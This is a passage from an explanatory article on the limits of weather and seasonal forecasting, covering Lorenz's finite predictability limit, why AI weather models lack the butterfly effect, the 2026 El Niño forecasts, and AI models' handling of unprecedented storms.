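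1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 days

The sum is finite, so a forecast of the 400-kilometre eddies cannot last longer than 2.7 days, even if the starting errors are confined to extremely small eddies. The table shows how little each improvement in measurement extends the forecast, and what would happen if errors needed the same 24 hours at every size.

| Starting errors only in eddies of | Time to saturate that size | Time until 400 km eddies are lost | The same, if every size took 24 hours |
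|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 200 km | 15 hours | 39 hours | 48 hours |
| 100 km | 9.5 hours | 49 hours | 72 hours |
| 50 km | 6 hours | 55 hours | 96 hours |
| 25 km | 3.8 hours | 58 hours | 120 hours |
| 12.5 km | 2.4 hours | 61 hours | 144 hours |
| almost nothing | almost none | 65 hours | no limit |

In the last column, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit because each halving adds another day, as in ordinary chaos. A fluid behaves this way if the wind speed in its eddies is proportional to their size, because the wind then takes the same time to cross each one. The atmosphere roughly follows this pattern in features much wider than 400 kilometres, so the strict limit on prediction comes from smaller features, including thunderstorms.

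Palmer illustrates this with a rounder factor of one half, which makes the sum 2. A weather model that is useful for seven days could then reach 14 days at most, however small its grid boxes. He also points out that Lorenz's 1972 lecture, which asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, was about the 1969 argument, although "butterfly effect" is now the popular name for chaos. Palmer calls the finite limit the "real butterfly effect" to distinguish it from the chaos in Lorenz's 1963 equations, which have no small eddies from which errors could spread.

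Lorenz estimated that cumulus clouds are predictable for about an hour, storm systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. His model was highly simplified and also inconsistent. It used equations for a two-dimensional fluid, whose winds would naturally follow the proportional pattern, but gave the fluid the cube-root winds of the real atmosphere. Richard Rotunno and Chris Snyder removed the inconsistency in 2008. *Atmospheric Predictability* (Durran and Gingrich, 2014) reports that the result hardly changed, because the wind pattern matters much more than the choice of equations.

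In real air, friction smooths out any eddy smaller than a few millimetres, so the series stops after about 27 halvings from 400 kilometres. The missing terms would have added less than a second to the 2.7 days, so forecasters can treat the limit as strict. When Palmer wrote in 2024, mathematicians had not yet settled whether the exact equations of fluid motion have a strict limit. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) adds that rapid spreading from small scales comes and goes in the atmosphere, and that ensembles can warn of it.

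### How a thunderstorm spoils a continental forecast

Tiny errors first grow in thunderstorms. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe three stages of error growth, which meteorologists worked out from detailed simulations. In the first, a tiny difference in temperature or moisture determines whether a cloud grows in one place or a few kilometres away, and the heat from condensation amplifies the difference. Within 6 to 12 hours, two simulations that started almost identical have unrelated clouds.

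In the second stage, the clouds disturb the air around them. Air flows outwards from their tops, and ripples called gravity waves carry the disturbance further. The Earth's rotation then turns part of the disturbance into errors in the winds that circle highs and lows. In the third stage, these errors double about once a day, as they do in everyday forecasts, until even the planet-sized patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks.

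Errors in present forecasts skip the first two stages. They are already large at the start in features hundreds or thousands of kilometres across, so the slower growth of the third stage begins at once. The main objection to Lorenz's emphasis on small eddies rests on this fact.

### Small errors in large features

Lorenz ran a second experiment in 1969 that most later researchers overlooked. He put an error in the largest eddies, equal in absolute size to the one he had put in the tiny eddies, and the forecast failed just as quickly. Durran and Gingrich, at the University of Washington, repeated both experiments with a slightly improved version of his model. They found that errors spread from large eddies to small ones much faster than from small to large. The error in the small eddies saturates almost at once, then spreads back to larger eddies as if it had started in the small ones.

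Winds are much stronger in large features than in small ones, so an error of a given absolute size is a far smaller proportion of the wind in a large feature. The wind's energy at each wavelength grows as the wavelength to the power 5/3, so it is 40^(5/3), or about 470, times as great at 400 kilometres as at 10. An error of 0.2 percent of the energy at 400 kilometres therefore does as much harm as being completely wrong at 10 kilometres.

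Durran and Gingrich apply the same 0.2 percent to wind speeds. But energy is proportional to the square of wind speed, so the matching wind error is nearly 5 percent. Durran and Weyn take the square root in a similar comparison two years later. The corrected figure weakens the claim for 10-kilometre features but barely affects it for butterflies. If butterflies all over the world flapped together and ruined the forecast at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a wind error of about 0.0003 percent at 400 kilometres, far smaller than any observing system will achieve, would do equal damage.

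They also tested which starting errors matter in practice. Their model has only 24 numbers, one for each range of wavelengths, yet its errors grew much like those in a full weather model's forecasts of two snowstorms on the US East Coast in 2010. When they deleted the starting errors in features smaller than 400 kilometres, the forecast from six hours onwards was no better. When they deleted the errors in larger features instead, the error at a wavelength of 100 kilometres took about three times as long to reach the same level.

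A model this simple leaves out thunderstorms, which spread errors unusually fast, so Durran and Weyn simulated squall lines, rows of thunderstorms that can stretch for hundreds of kilometres. They ran 25 simulations with small random temperature changes that repeated every 8 kilometres, and 25 more with changes a quarter as strong that repeated every 128 kilometres. All 50 started from the same three bubbles of warm air. After four hours, some squall lines were short and others long, and the spread of outcomes was practically the same in both sets. Features smaller than 25 kilometres had become completely unpredictable.

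The atmosphere's natural temperature variations are about ten times stronger at 128 kilometres than at 8. Relative to these variations, the broad errors were only one-fortieth as large as the narrow ones, but they degraded the forecasts just as much. Durran and Weyn conclude that forecasts of thunderstorms more than three or four hours ahead would improve most with better measurements of features about 100 kilometres wide. Their simulated storms grew in an atmosphere that was the same everywhere at the start, without fronts or hills, so the exact figures may not apply to real storms.

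These results concern the practical limit and do not refute the intrinsic one. Sun and Zhang (2016), in *Intrinsic versus Practical Limits of Atmospheric Predictability*, found that with errors as large as today's, forecasts still improve when the starting error shrinks, especially for large weather features. Selz and Craig (2023) estimated that butterfly-like growth usually becomes the main limit only once the starting error falls to 10 to 20 percent of today's. Such growth may already matter on some days and in the tropics, where thunderstorms dominate the weather.

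### AI models that lack the butterfly effect

Researchers study the butterfly effect by running a weather model twice, with a tiny change to the starting conditions. Observing the effect directly would take a second Earth, identical except for that change. Tobias Selz and George Craig ran this experiment in 2023 with Huawei's Pangu-Weather and with ICON, a physics-based model from Germany.

They started five forecasts of each kind from slightly different states on 26 June 2021, a day with many thunderstorms over North America. The differences were as large as the real uncertainty in today's starting states in one set, and a thousand times smaller in the other. They measured how far the winds about nine kilometres up drifted apart over three days, using the energy of the differences between forecasts.

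With the realistic differences, the two models behaved alike after the first day. But in ICON, the tiny differences grew extremely fast within hours, and their growth slowed to the ordinary pace after about two days. In Pangu-Weather, the energy of the tiny differences only tripled in three days, which left it about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON.

If Pangu-Weather were right, the atmosphere would thus have no predictability limit. A thousandfold cut in the starting error reduces its energy a millionfold, and at Pangu-Weather's growth rate of about 2.2 per day, the error needs ln(1,000,000)/2.2, or about 6 days, to grow back to its original size. Each further thousandfold cut would add another 6 days, without end. Selz and Craig were not surprised, because the reanalysis used for training is never accurate enough to show how a tiny error grows, so the network can only fit the growth of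 errors as large as today's.

Their test covered one AI model and one starting date. The 2026 study used the same date but tested six AI models of very different designs, including GraphCast and NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with a neural network. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a model with five times as many adjustable numbers, showed no rapid error growth.

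GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM did show some rapid early growth when they ran on graphics processors, the usual hardware for AI. On ordinary processors, the rapid growth disappeared from FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and the differences in GraphCast shrank about fivefold. GenCast would not run on them. The atmosphere's behaviour cannot depend on the type of chip, so Selz and Craig attribute this growth to rounding errors. The maps support their explanation, because the differences in these four models appeared as noise with no close relation to the rain, whereas in ICON they first appeared where it was raining heavily.

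The blurriness of AI forecasts does not explain why they lack the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig also ran ICON on a grid with 80-kilometre boxes, which made it about as smooth as most of the AI models, and tiny differences still grew very fast. Because the designs of the AI models differed so much, Selz and Craig suspect that the training data is responsible.

### A toy atmosphere with two scales

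Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested that suspicion in August 2026 with a system small enough for them to control everything the network trains on. Lorenz proposed it in 1996, and it is known as the two-scale Lorenz 96 system. Eight slow variables, X₁ to X₈, sit in a ring and stand for large-scale weather. Each is tied to 32 fast variables, called Y, which stand for small eddies and clouds. With the values Hassanzadeh and colleagues used, the rules are

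dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (sum of the 32 Y's tied to Xᵢ)

dYⱼ/dt = −100 Yⱼ₊₁(Yⱼ₊₂ − Yⱼ₋₁) − 10 Yⱼ + Xᵢ

In the first rule, the product passes disturbances around the ring, and −Xᵢ acts as friction. The 20 is a steady push, like the Sun's heating, and the last term is the effect of the small eddies. The second rule has the same form but runs about ten times faster. One unit of time corresponds to about five days of weather.

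The researchers solved these equations in steps equivalent to 36 minutes and trained networks of the same design on the results. The training data included either all 264 variables or only the slow ones, sampled at every step, every fifth step or every tenth step. Networks trained on all the variables at every step received the complete data. Training on only the slow variables at every tenth step, or every six hours, resembles training an AI weather model on a reanalysis.

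| Training data | Error in forecasts of the slow variables | Growth of tiny errors |
|---|---|---|
| Slow variables only, every 6 hours | smallest | slow, at the same rate whatever their size |
| All variables, every 36 minutes | about 7 times larger | very fast at first, as in the true equations |

The network trained on complete data imitated the system better than the one trained only on slow variables, but its forecasts were worse. In the true system, a tiny error grows 2.7-fold about every five hours, even in the slow variables, because errors keep spreading to them from the fast ones. In the network trained only on slow variables, errors grew about eight times more slowly.

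Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the coarse-graining of the training data. The small eddies still affect how the slow variables change from one snapshot to the next, so a network can fit their average effect without tracking any single eddy. It then has no errors in small eddies to amplify. Physics-based models must either compute small features, along with the errors in them, or replace them with approximate formulas, and these formulas are the main source of the models' faults.

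The gain is limited because a network that leaves out the small eddies cannot predict what they will do on a particular day. Those eddies still change the course of the real weather, so the network's slow error growth is weak evidence of how long the weather itself stays predictable.

### Pangu-Weather with shorter steps

Hassanzadeh and colleagues went back to Pangu-Weather to see whether the same trade-off holds in a real AI weather model. Huawei had trained four versions of it, which move forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Forecasters normally rely on the 24-hour version and use the others only to fill in the hours between. Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead ran each version continuously, starting from one date in each month of 2020 and 2021.

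The 24-hour version stayed useful for 9.3 days, by the usual threshold of 0.6 in anomaly correlation, and the 1-hour version for 2.0 days. But tiny errors grew slowly in the 24-hour version, whatever their size, while in the 1-hour version they grew fast, starting in small features and spreading to larger ones. The growth in the 1-hour version was close to that in ICON.

This fits the explanation, but the evidence is weaker than in the toy system. A 1-hour model takes 24 steps to cover a day, and each step adds its own error, so its forecasts would probably lose accuracy faster even without a butterfly effect. In the toy system, short steps alone did not produce the fast growth when the small variables were missing, which is evidence against this rival explanation. Nobody can run the same check on Pangu-Weather, because the reanalysis lacks the small features.

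The 1-hour version also became unstable near the poles, a region the researchers left out of their main measurements. Its forecasts diverged more at the smallest scales than real weather allows, and the early differences between them did not always grow fastest where it rained. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore call the growth "butterfly-like" rather than claim it is the real butterfly effect. The loss of seven days of useful forecasts is solid, but its cause is less certain.

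### Forecasting the past

In the same paper, Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks on the reanalysis with the inputs and outputs swapped, so that each network calculated yesterday's weather from today's. One of these networks gave useful results up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its counterpart trained in the usual direction.

Physics suggests that running a weather model backwards should fail almost at once. Friction and mixing erase differences, and small ones go first. If a temperature ripple 10 centimetres long fades 2.7-fold in an hour, a 5-centimetre ripple fades 55-fold in that time and a 2.5-centimetre ripple about 9 million-fold. A computer running the mixing backwards has to multiply each ripple by the factor it faded by, so a tiny error in the smallest one swamps everything else. When the researchers ran the exact Lorenz 96 equations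 backwards, the numbers blew up within a day or so.

Coarse-graining again accounts for the difference. Training data without small, fast features contain little of the mixing that makes the past hard to recover. In the toy system, the backward networks worked when trained on slow variables every six hours and blew up when trained on everything. In all the tests, the past was still harder to predict than the future, especially in the tropics, where rain and mixing are stronger. Observations keep correcting the reanalysis, which could have produced this gap, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues repeated the experiment on output from a simplified climate model. They found an even larger gap.

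The backward forecasts raise the question of whether AI models learn only what moving weather looks like, since a film plays backwards as easily as forwards. Hassanzadeh and colleagues doubt this, because networks of the same design behave more like the physical system as their data become more complete. Craig, Selz and colleagues go further in *The physics of AI weather models* (2026). They found evidence that AI models of different designs represent the atmosphere in similar ways, and they argue that the models may be solving physical equations, though perhaps not the ones in conventional weather models.

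### What coarse data may cost

AI models' lack of a butterfly effect appears to be an advantage when forecasting large weather patterns a week ahead, but it may be a drawback for other uses. If an AI ensemble started from very small differences, its forecasts would stay too close together and make forecasters overconfident. This matters little on average at today's level of starting error, where Selz and Craig found that forecasts from AI and physics-based models spread apart at similar rates. It would matter more if observations became much better, or for forecasts several weeks ahead.

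Hassanzadeh and colleagues worry most about AI models that simulate climate over decades. Developers often train these on detailed physics-based simulations, which they first average over boxes about 100 kilometres wide and intervals of hours or a day. Weather modellers have successfully left out some physics before. Many models use equations without sound waves, which take a lot of computing to simulate and hardly affect the weather. But averaging removes small clouds and eddies, which move heat and moisture that shape the climate.

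Adding physics or more varied data does not always restore rapid error growth. NeuralGCM has a physics-based core and Aurora was trained on many kinds of data, but both lack this effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest adding a memory of past states and some randomness to stand in for the lost features. They have not yet shown that this restores rapid error growth, or that it can do so without making the forecasts worse.

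### Limits for any forecaster

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits any forecaster, however intelligent, because measurements have finite precision. In a chaotic system, even uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow to visible size surprisingly fast. A superintelligent AI might therefore predict the statistics of such a system better than people can, but it could not follow the details for long. They think parts of human behaviour may be unpredictable for the same reason, which would make people harder to manipulate. Critics reply that humans face the same limit and still plan successfully, so it does not show how much room there is for something smarter. They add that people can often control a system without predicting it. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright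 without any forecast of its swings. Likewise, a town can protect its people by building storm shelters, without knowing a week ahead which afternoon a tornado will come.

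## El Niño: seasonal averages forecast months ahead

Daily weather becomes unpredictable after about two weeks, but forecasters can still usefully predict a season's average weather several months ahead. Much of their skill at this depends on El Niño, a warming of the surface of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that returns every two to seven years and usually lasts nine to twelve months. La Niña is the cool phase of the same cycle, which meteorologists call the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, or ENSO. The warm water changes where tropical thunderstorms form, which shifts jet streams and storm tracks around the world (University of Miami, *June 2026 ENSO update*, 2026).

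Forecasters track El Niño in a strip of ocean south of Hawaii called the Niño-3.4 region, which stretches about 5,500 kilometres along the equator. They compare its surface temperature with the long-term average. If the water stays at least 0.5°C warmer than average and the winds change to match, they call it El Niño. An El Niño is strong at 1.5°C above average and very strong at 2°C.

### Two kinds of prediction

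In 1975 Lorenz distinguished two kinds of prediction. A prediction from a starting state, such as a weather forecast, uses the current state of the air to calculate what will happen next. A prediction from outside conditions ignores the current state and estimates how a system's averages respond to something that acts on it. For example, anyone can forecast that July in Oslo will be warmer than January without knowing today's weather, because the Earth's tilt gives Oslo more sunlight in July.

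Lorenz's 1963 equations allow both kinds of prediction. Raising the heating parameter from 28 to 35 moves the two steady states up from z = 27 to z = 34, and the wings of the attractor move up with them. Nobody can predict where on the wings the path will be at a distant time, but its average height will be greater wherever it started.

Seasonal forecasting uses both an outside condition and a starting state. The warmth of the sea surface acts as an outside condition on the atmosphere, much like the heating in Lorenz's equations, but forecasters must first predict it from the present state of the ocean. They can do this months ahead because water changes temperature so slowly. Warming the air above one square metre of sea, which has a mass of about 10 tonnes, by one degree takes about 10 million joules. The same heat would warm only the top 2.5 metres of the sea by one degree, and the warm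 upper layer of the tropical Pacific is often more than 100 metres deep.

### How the Pacific warms

In a normal year the trade winds blow from east to west along the equator and push warm surface water towards Indonesia. This makes the warm layer thick in the west and thin off South America, where cold water from below reaches the surface. The warm water in the west heats the air above it. The air rises and loses its moisture as rain, and air from the east flows in to replace it, which keeps the trade winds blowing.

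El Niño develops when some of this warm water moves back east. The trigger is often a westerly wind burst, a spell of days or weeks in which the trade winds over the western Pacific weaken or reverse. The burst sends a pulse called a Kelvin wave eastwards along the equator, which pushes the cold water deeper as it passes. The wave travels at about 2.5 metres per second, or 216 kilometres a day, so it takes about two months to cross 13,000 kilometres of ocean, and forecasters can track it on the way. The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), a set of charts that the US weather and ocean agency NOAA updates weekly, dates the waves behind the 2026 event to December 2025 and January, March and June 2026.

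When the cold water off South America lies too deep to reach the surface, the sea surface there warms. The temperature contrast between west and east shrinks, the trade winds that depend on it weaken further, and more warm water moves east. Jacob Bjerknes described this feedback in the 1960s. The warming eventually ends because, over many months, the warm water drains north and south from the equator. The cold water then rises again and often brings La Niña. The Climate Prediction Center's charts show that the heat in the top 300 metres is greatest before and early in an El Niño, and least before and early in a La Niña.

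A pair of invented rules shows why that stored heat is so useful to a forecaster. Let T be how far the surface is above its normal temperature, and h the extra heat stored below, in comparable units:

T next month = 0.9 T + 0.2 h

h next month = h − 0.1 T

In a simple model of El Niño, surface warmth fades by a tenth each month, stored heat adds to it, and a warm surface drains the stored heat. If the surface starts at its normal temperature, T = 0, with stored heat of h = 1, T is 0.2 after one month and 0.54 after three. It peaks at 0.98 after nine months, falls back to zero after about 23 and then turns negative, as in La Niña. Someone who measured only the surface at the start would have had no reason to expect these changes.

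Westerly wind bursts make the real ocean less predictable because they are weather. Forecasters can see that the Pacific holds enough heat for an El Niño, but they cannot predict in March whether the wind will blow from the west in July. Chaos in the atmosphere therefore still limits the forecast, mostly by making the event's strength uncertain.

### The spring barrier

Forecasts made between June and December are better than those made between February and May, according to IRI's *ENSO Forecast* (2026), from Columbia University's climate research institute. Forecasters call this the spring predictability barrier. The eastern Pacific is at its warmest in the northern spring, so the east-west temperature contrast that drives the trade winds is small and the feedback between wind and water is weak. Earlier El Niño and La Niña events have usually faded by then, and new ones are too weak to distinguish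 from passing disturbances. Over the summer the feedback strengthens and amplifies any small warming or cooling, including one caused by a chance wind burst.

Lead time alone is therefore a poor guide to how much to trust an El Niño forecast. A June forecast for December and a February forecast for August both have a lead time of six months, but only the February forecast spans the spring.

IRI's El Niño odds account for the spring predictability barrier. IRI averages the predictions of more than 20 models and puts a bell curve around the average, with a width based on how far such forecasts have missed in the past for that season and lead time. Suppose the average is 1.5°C above normal and the typical miss is 0.8°C. The El Niño threshold of 0.5°C is then 1.25 typical misses below the average, so the chance of exceeding it is 89 percent. If the typical miss were 0.4°C, as it might be for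 a forecast made later in the year, the chance would be 99 percent.

### The 2026 forecasts, month by month

The year 2026 began with a weak La Niña. The January issue of the Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) mentioned only "growing chances of El Niño" later on. The water below the surface had just become slightly warmer than average. In February the center put the chance of El Niño from late summer at 50 to 60 percent. The World Meteorological Organization's *El Niño/La Niña Update (February 2026)* (2026) forecast neutral conditions until July, with El Niño possible.

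The outlook changed in March. A westerly wind burst that began at the end of February lasted through March, and a new Kelvin wave set off across the Pacific. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather collected 433 forecasts from 11 models and published them in Skeptical Science's *The El Niño cometh* (2026). They centred on a warming of about 2.5°C by late 2026, much more than the modest event models had forecast in January and February.

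The Climate Prediction Center's forecasters, who weigh the models against their own judgement, moved more slowly:

| Date | Chance of El Niño | Chance of a strong event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | 50–60% from late summer | not stated |
| 12 March | 62% for June–August | 1 in 3 of reaching 1.5°C |
| 9 April | 61% for May–July | 1 in 4 of reaching 2°C |
| 14 May | 82% for May–July | no strength category above 37% |
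| 11 June | already present | 63% of exceeding 2°C |
| 13 August | already present | over 90% of a very strong event, 69% of a record |
| 12 November | already present | about 60% of a record |

The March odds of a strong event came with a warning that the strength remained "very uncertain". In April the Climate Prediction Center explained that a very strong event would need westerly winds to continue through the summer, "which is not assured". In May it added that the strongest events on record all had a firm link between ocean and atmosphere through the summer, and nobody yet knew whether the 2026 event would. The August odds come from *Science Bulletins* (2026) by CVF-V20, a group of climate-vulnerable countries. The bulletins also report that by July the event was strengthening faster than NOAA had expected in June.

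ECMWF's April forecast was much bolder. Its ensemble members ranged from 1.7°C to 3.3°C above normal for the Niño-3.4 region in September. In *How confident should we be in a prediction of El Niño?*, ECMWF's Stockdale (2026) warned against taking that range at face value, because a single model is typically overconfident and the outcome sometimes falls outside its ensemble. The European Union's Copernicus service pools ensembles from eight forecasting centres to reduce this problem, and its range for the end of summer was 0.2°C to 3.3°C. Most of the eight ensembles gave a high probability of more than 1°C, but two included values of 0.5°C or less.

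El Niño conditions developed in May. By October, the Climate Prediction Center put the Niño-3.4 region at 2.5°C above normal, and some water deep in the eastern Pacific was more than 10°C warmer than usual. A single event cannot show that the forecast odds of a very strong event, 1 in 4, were wrong, though they look low in hindsight.

### Comparing like with like

NOAA and ECMWF were forecasting slightly different measures. ECMWF's April figures compare the temperature of the Niño-3.4 region with its average for 1981 to 2010. Since February 2026 NOAA has used a relative index, which also subtracts the warming of the tropics as a whole. If the region is 3.0°C above normal and the tropics are 0.9°C above normal, the difference is 2.1°C, which NOAA then rescales so that the new index varies as much as the old one. Stockdale (2026), in *Measuring the strength of El Niño*, explains that such indices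 are used because, as the whole ocean warms, the old measure makes recent El Niños look stronger than they were and La Niñas weaker.

How accurate ECMWF's forecast looks depends on the index. NOAA's relative index averaged 2.0°C for August to October, near the bottom of ECMWF's September range. But Inquisitr's *El Niño is strongest on record, WMO says* (2026) reports that, according to UN scientists, the region averaged more than 3°C above normal over the previous few months, which is near the top. The second comparison is fairer because ECMWF's figures, unlike NOAA's relative index, did not subtract the warming of the tropics. It is still rough, since the report does not give the exact months or the baseline. On that evidence, the ensemble correctly forecast a very strong event, but its average was probably somewhat low.

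The same difference explains a disagreement about the record. On 3 December, WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) called the event the strongest since modern records began in 1950, but NOAA had not done so. For NOAA, a record requires the relative index to average at least 2.5°C over three months. The index was 2.5°C in October and 2.4°C in the last weekly reading in November, so a record on that measure depends on about a tenth of a degree. NOAA uses different sets of ocean temperatures for its weekly readings and its historical index, and IRI says the gap between them can reach half a degree, which is larger than that margin.

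Part of the gap between NOAA's odds and the models' odds in April has a similar cause. On 9 April, NOAA's Climate Prediction Center gave El Niño a 61 percent chance for May to July, while IRI's calculation from models alone gave 88 percent on 20 April. IRI used the older index and had eleven more days of data, so the difference is not only due to the caution of NOAA's forecasters.

### The spring forecast that failed

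Forecasters had good reason for caution. In March and April 2017, the three systems then in the Copernicus archive had also indicated that El Niño was fairly likely and could be large, with a small chance of no warming at all. The Niño-3.4 region did warm until the middle of the summer, but then it cooled. By winter a moderate La Niña had developed, outside the range of all three systems' spring forecasts. The forecasts did not begin to show that this could happen until June or July.

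Stockdale calls March 2017 the worst March forecast of ECMWF's system from 1993 to 2025. Today's models do no better when run from the conditions of early 2017, and he says scientists still don't fully understand why. One clue is that the warmth below the surface was much weaker and more scattered in March 2017 than in March 2026. Stockdale speculated in April that the stronger signal of 2026 would be harder for the winds to disrupt, and he was right. The forecasts of spring 2023 had also turned out well, though the signal was weaker than in 2026. The 2023 El Niño reached 2°C, slightly more than the average of the April forecasts.

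One failure in 33 years is too little evidence to say how often such failures happen. A 33-year record would have a 28 percent chance of containing at least one if they came once a century on average, and a 14 percent chance of containing no more than one if they came once a decade. A reliable estimate would need more springs, and the ocean will be warmer in those springs than it was during the record. ECMWF corrects its forecasts for the errors its model has made in past years, and Stockdale thinks the correction may work slightly less well as the climate changes.

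### Models with little or no physics

A model can forecast El Niño without the full equations of the ocean. US CLIVAR's *Simple ocean-based model shows El Niño forecast skill* (2026) describes one by Yuxin Wang and colleagues at the University of Hawaii that uses only sea surface temperatures and sea level. Water expands as it warms, so a higher sea level indicates more heat stored below the surface. The model works like the two invented rules above, but with many more variables and with numbers estimated from past data separately for different times of year, such as spring and autumn.

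Wang and colleagues tested the model on six decades of past conditions and found skill up to 15 months ahead, better than the similar statistical model that forecasters now use. In April 2026 it forecast a strong El Niño, up to 3°C above normal, towards the end of the year. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble gave much the same forecast that month, although the statistical model needs little computing. They probably agreed because only a few quantities matter for seasonal averages, chiefly the stored heat and the pattern of surface temperatures across the oceans.

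Neural networks have few El Niños to learn from. One occurs every two to seven years, so there have been somewhere between 11 and 38 since 1950. In 2019 Yoo-Geun Ham and colleagues addressed this by training a network first on simulations from physics-based climate models and then on a reanalysis of the real ocean. In tests on the years 1984 to 2017, its forecasts up to 17 months ahead had a correlation above 0.5 with what happened. The physics-based systems they compared it with could not match that range. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation, so a forecast 17 months ahead is still imprecise.

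Both results come from forecasts of years that had already passed, and researchers who know the outcome can unintentionally tune a model towards it. IRI cautions that nobody has compared the skill of the models in its collection by a uniform method. It gives the statistical and physics-based models equal weight. NOAA also runs both kinds side by side, and the Climate Prediction Center's *Forecast Forum* (2026) tells users to expect "only modest skill".

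### What a correct forecast leaves open

Knowing in January exactly how warm the Pacific would become would not have been enough to predict which places would flood. In its May bulletin, the Climate Prediction Center wrote that stronger El Niño events only make certain impacts more likely. WMO's *El Niño set to become very strong* says that conditions in the Indian and Atlantic Oceans can also change the effects, and so can events high above the Arctic. In November 2026 the air about 20 miles above the Arctic warmed suddenly, which can send cold air south for weeks. Climate.us' *Polar vortex takeover over the ENSO blog* (2026) discusses what that might mean for the American winter.

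Some of the usual effects did arrive. Inquisitr lists floods in Peru and Ecuador, and emergency measures against water shortages in El Salvador, Honduras, Colombia, Panama and Fiji. For many places, though, the forecast shifts the odds only modestly. El Niño makes it harder for hurricanes to form over the Atlantic, but in June, with a strong event on the way, NOAA's outlook gave only a 55 percent chance of a quieter-than-average season.

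A shift in the average changes the odds of an extreme season. Suppose rainfall in a farming district varies from year to year along a bell curve, and a drought is a season so dry that it normally occurs one year in ten. If El Niño lowers average rainfall by half of the typical yearly variation, the chance of drought rises from 10 percent to 22 percent. If a stronger event lowers it by the full variation, the chance rises to 39 percent, so a drought is still less likely than not.

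Such a forecast can still be worth acting on. A farmer who would lose 100 in a drought could prevent the loss by spending 15 on stored water. In an ordinary year, the chance of drought is 10 percent, so the expected loss is 10 and the water is not worth buying. When the chance is 22 percent, the expected loss is 22 and the water is worth buying, even though the farmer will not need it in nearly four out of five such seasons.

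## Record-breaking weather: events with no example in the record

A forecast can fail before small errors have had time to grow if the data behind it contain nothing like the coming event. In 2019 Sebastian Scher and Gabriele Messori showed this with Lorenz's three equations from 1963. A neural network trained on the whole attractor reproduced it almost perfectly, but when they left part of the attractor out of the training data, the network did very badly in that part. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, describes the experiment.

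AI weather models face the same problem, since they learn from only about 40 years of weather. Meteorologists call an event that is physically possible but absent from the record a gray swan. They disagree about how well AI models can forecast one.

### Training without the strongest storms

Real gray swans are too rare for a controlled test, so Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, made artificial ones. They trained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 with the strongest tropical cyclones removed. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers deleted every snapshot with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. They then tested the model on 20 storms from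 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the top of the scale, with pressures below 970 hPa in ERA5.

For comparison, the researchers trained five copies of FourCastNet on each of four other versions of the data. They started every copy from 51 slightly different states, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each version.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
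| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong tropical storms removed everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from one ocean basin | Storms there strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a single day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the model trained on the full data reached Category 5, about a day late. Without strong storms in the training data, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days. People relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a much weaker storm. The usual scores would not have revealed the fault, because the model trained without strong storms did as well as the other models on everyday weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones.

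The random deletion shows that a smaller training set was not the cause. The training data also still included many mid-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa. But wind rises steeply as pressure falls in tropical cyclones, while the two are only loosely related in mid-latitude storms. Because the network fits the relationships among all its variables, mid-latitude storms with similar pressures but different winds did not help.

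Training on strong tropical cyclones from other oceans helped. When Sun and colleagues removed such storms only from the western Pacific training data, the forecasts matched those of the fully trained model for 3 of the 13 test storms there. They tested only one AI model and one kind of extreme. They expect other AI models to share the limit because those models learn in much the same way, but say that other extremes need their own tests.

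### Dubai's rain, and similar storms elsewhere

*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports that 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, fell at Dubai Airport on 16 April 2024. ERA5 gives a lower figure because it averages rainfall over large boxes. In an area 100 kilometres square around the city, ERA5's 12-hour rainfall peaked at 60 mm, up from a previous maximum of 33 mm between 1979 and 2021.

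Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* that GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi, another AI model, got the place and timing right five days ahead, but it predicted a peak below 33 mm.

Sun and colleagues argue that GraphCast succeeded through translocation, meaning that it learned from similar storms in other places, rather than by extrapolating from Dubai's weaker storms. The training data contained many mid-latitude storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain as Dubai's or more. GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai also responds to changes in its input from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific, even over a single six-hour step. This shows that the network links distant regions, but it does not prove that it learned Dubai's rain from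 them. Proving that would require retraining GraphCast without the similar storms, which Sun and colleagues considered too expensive.

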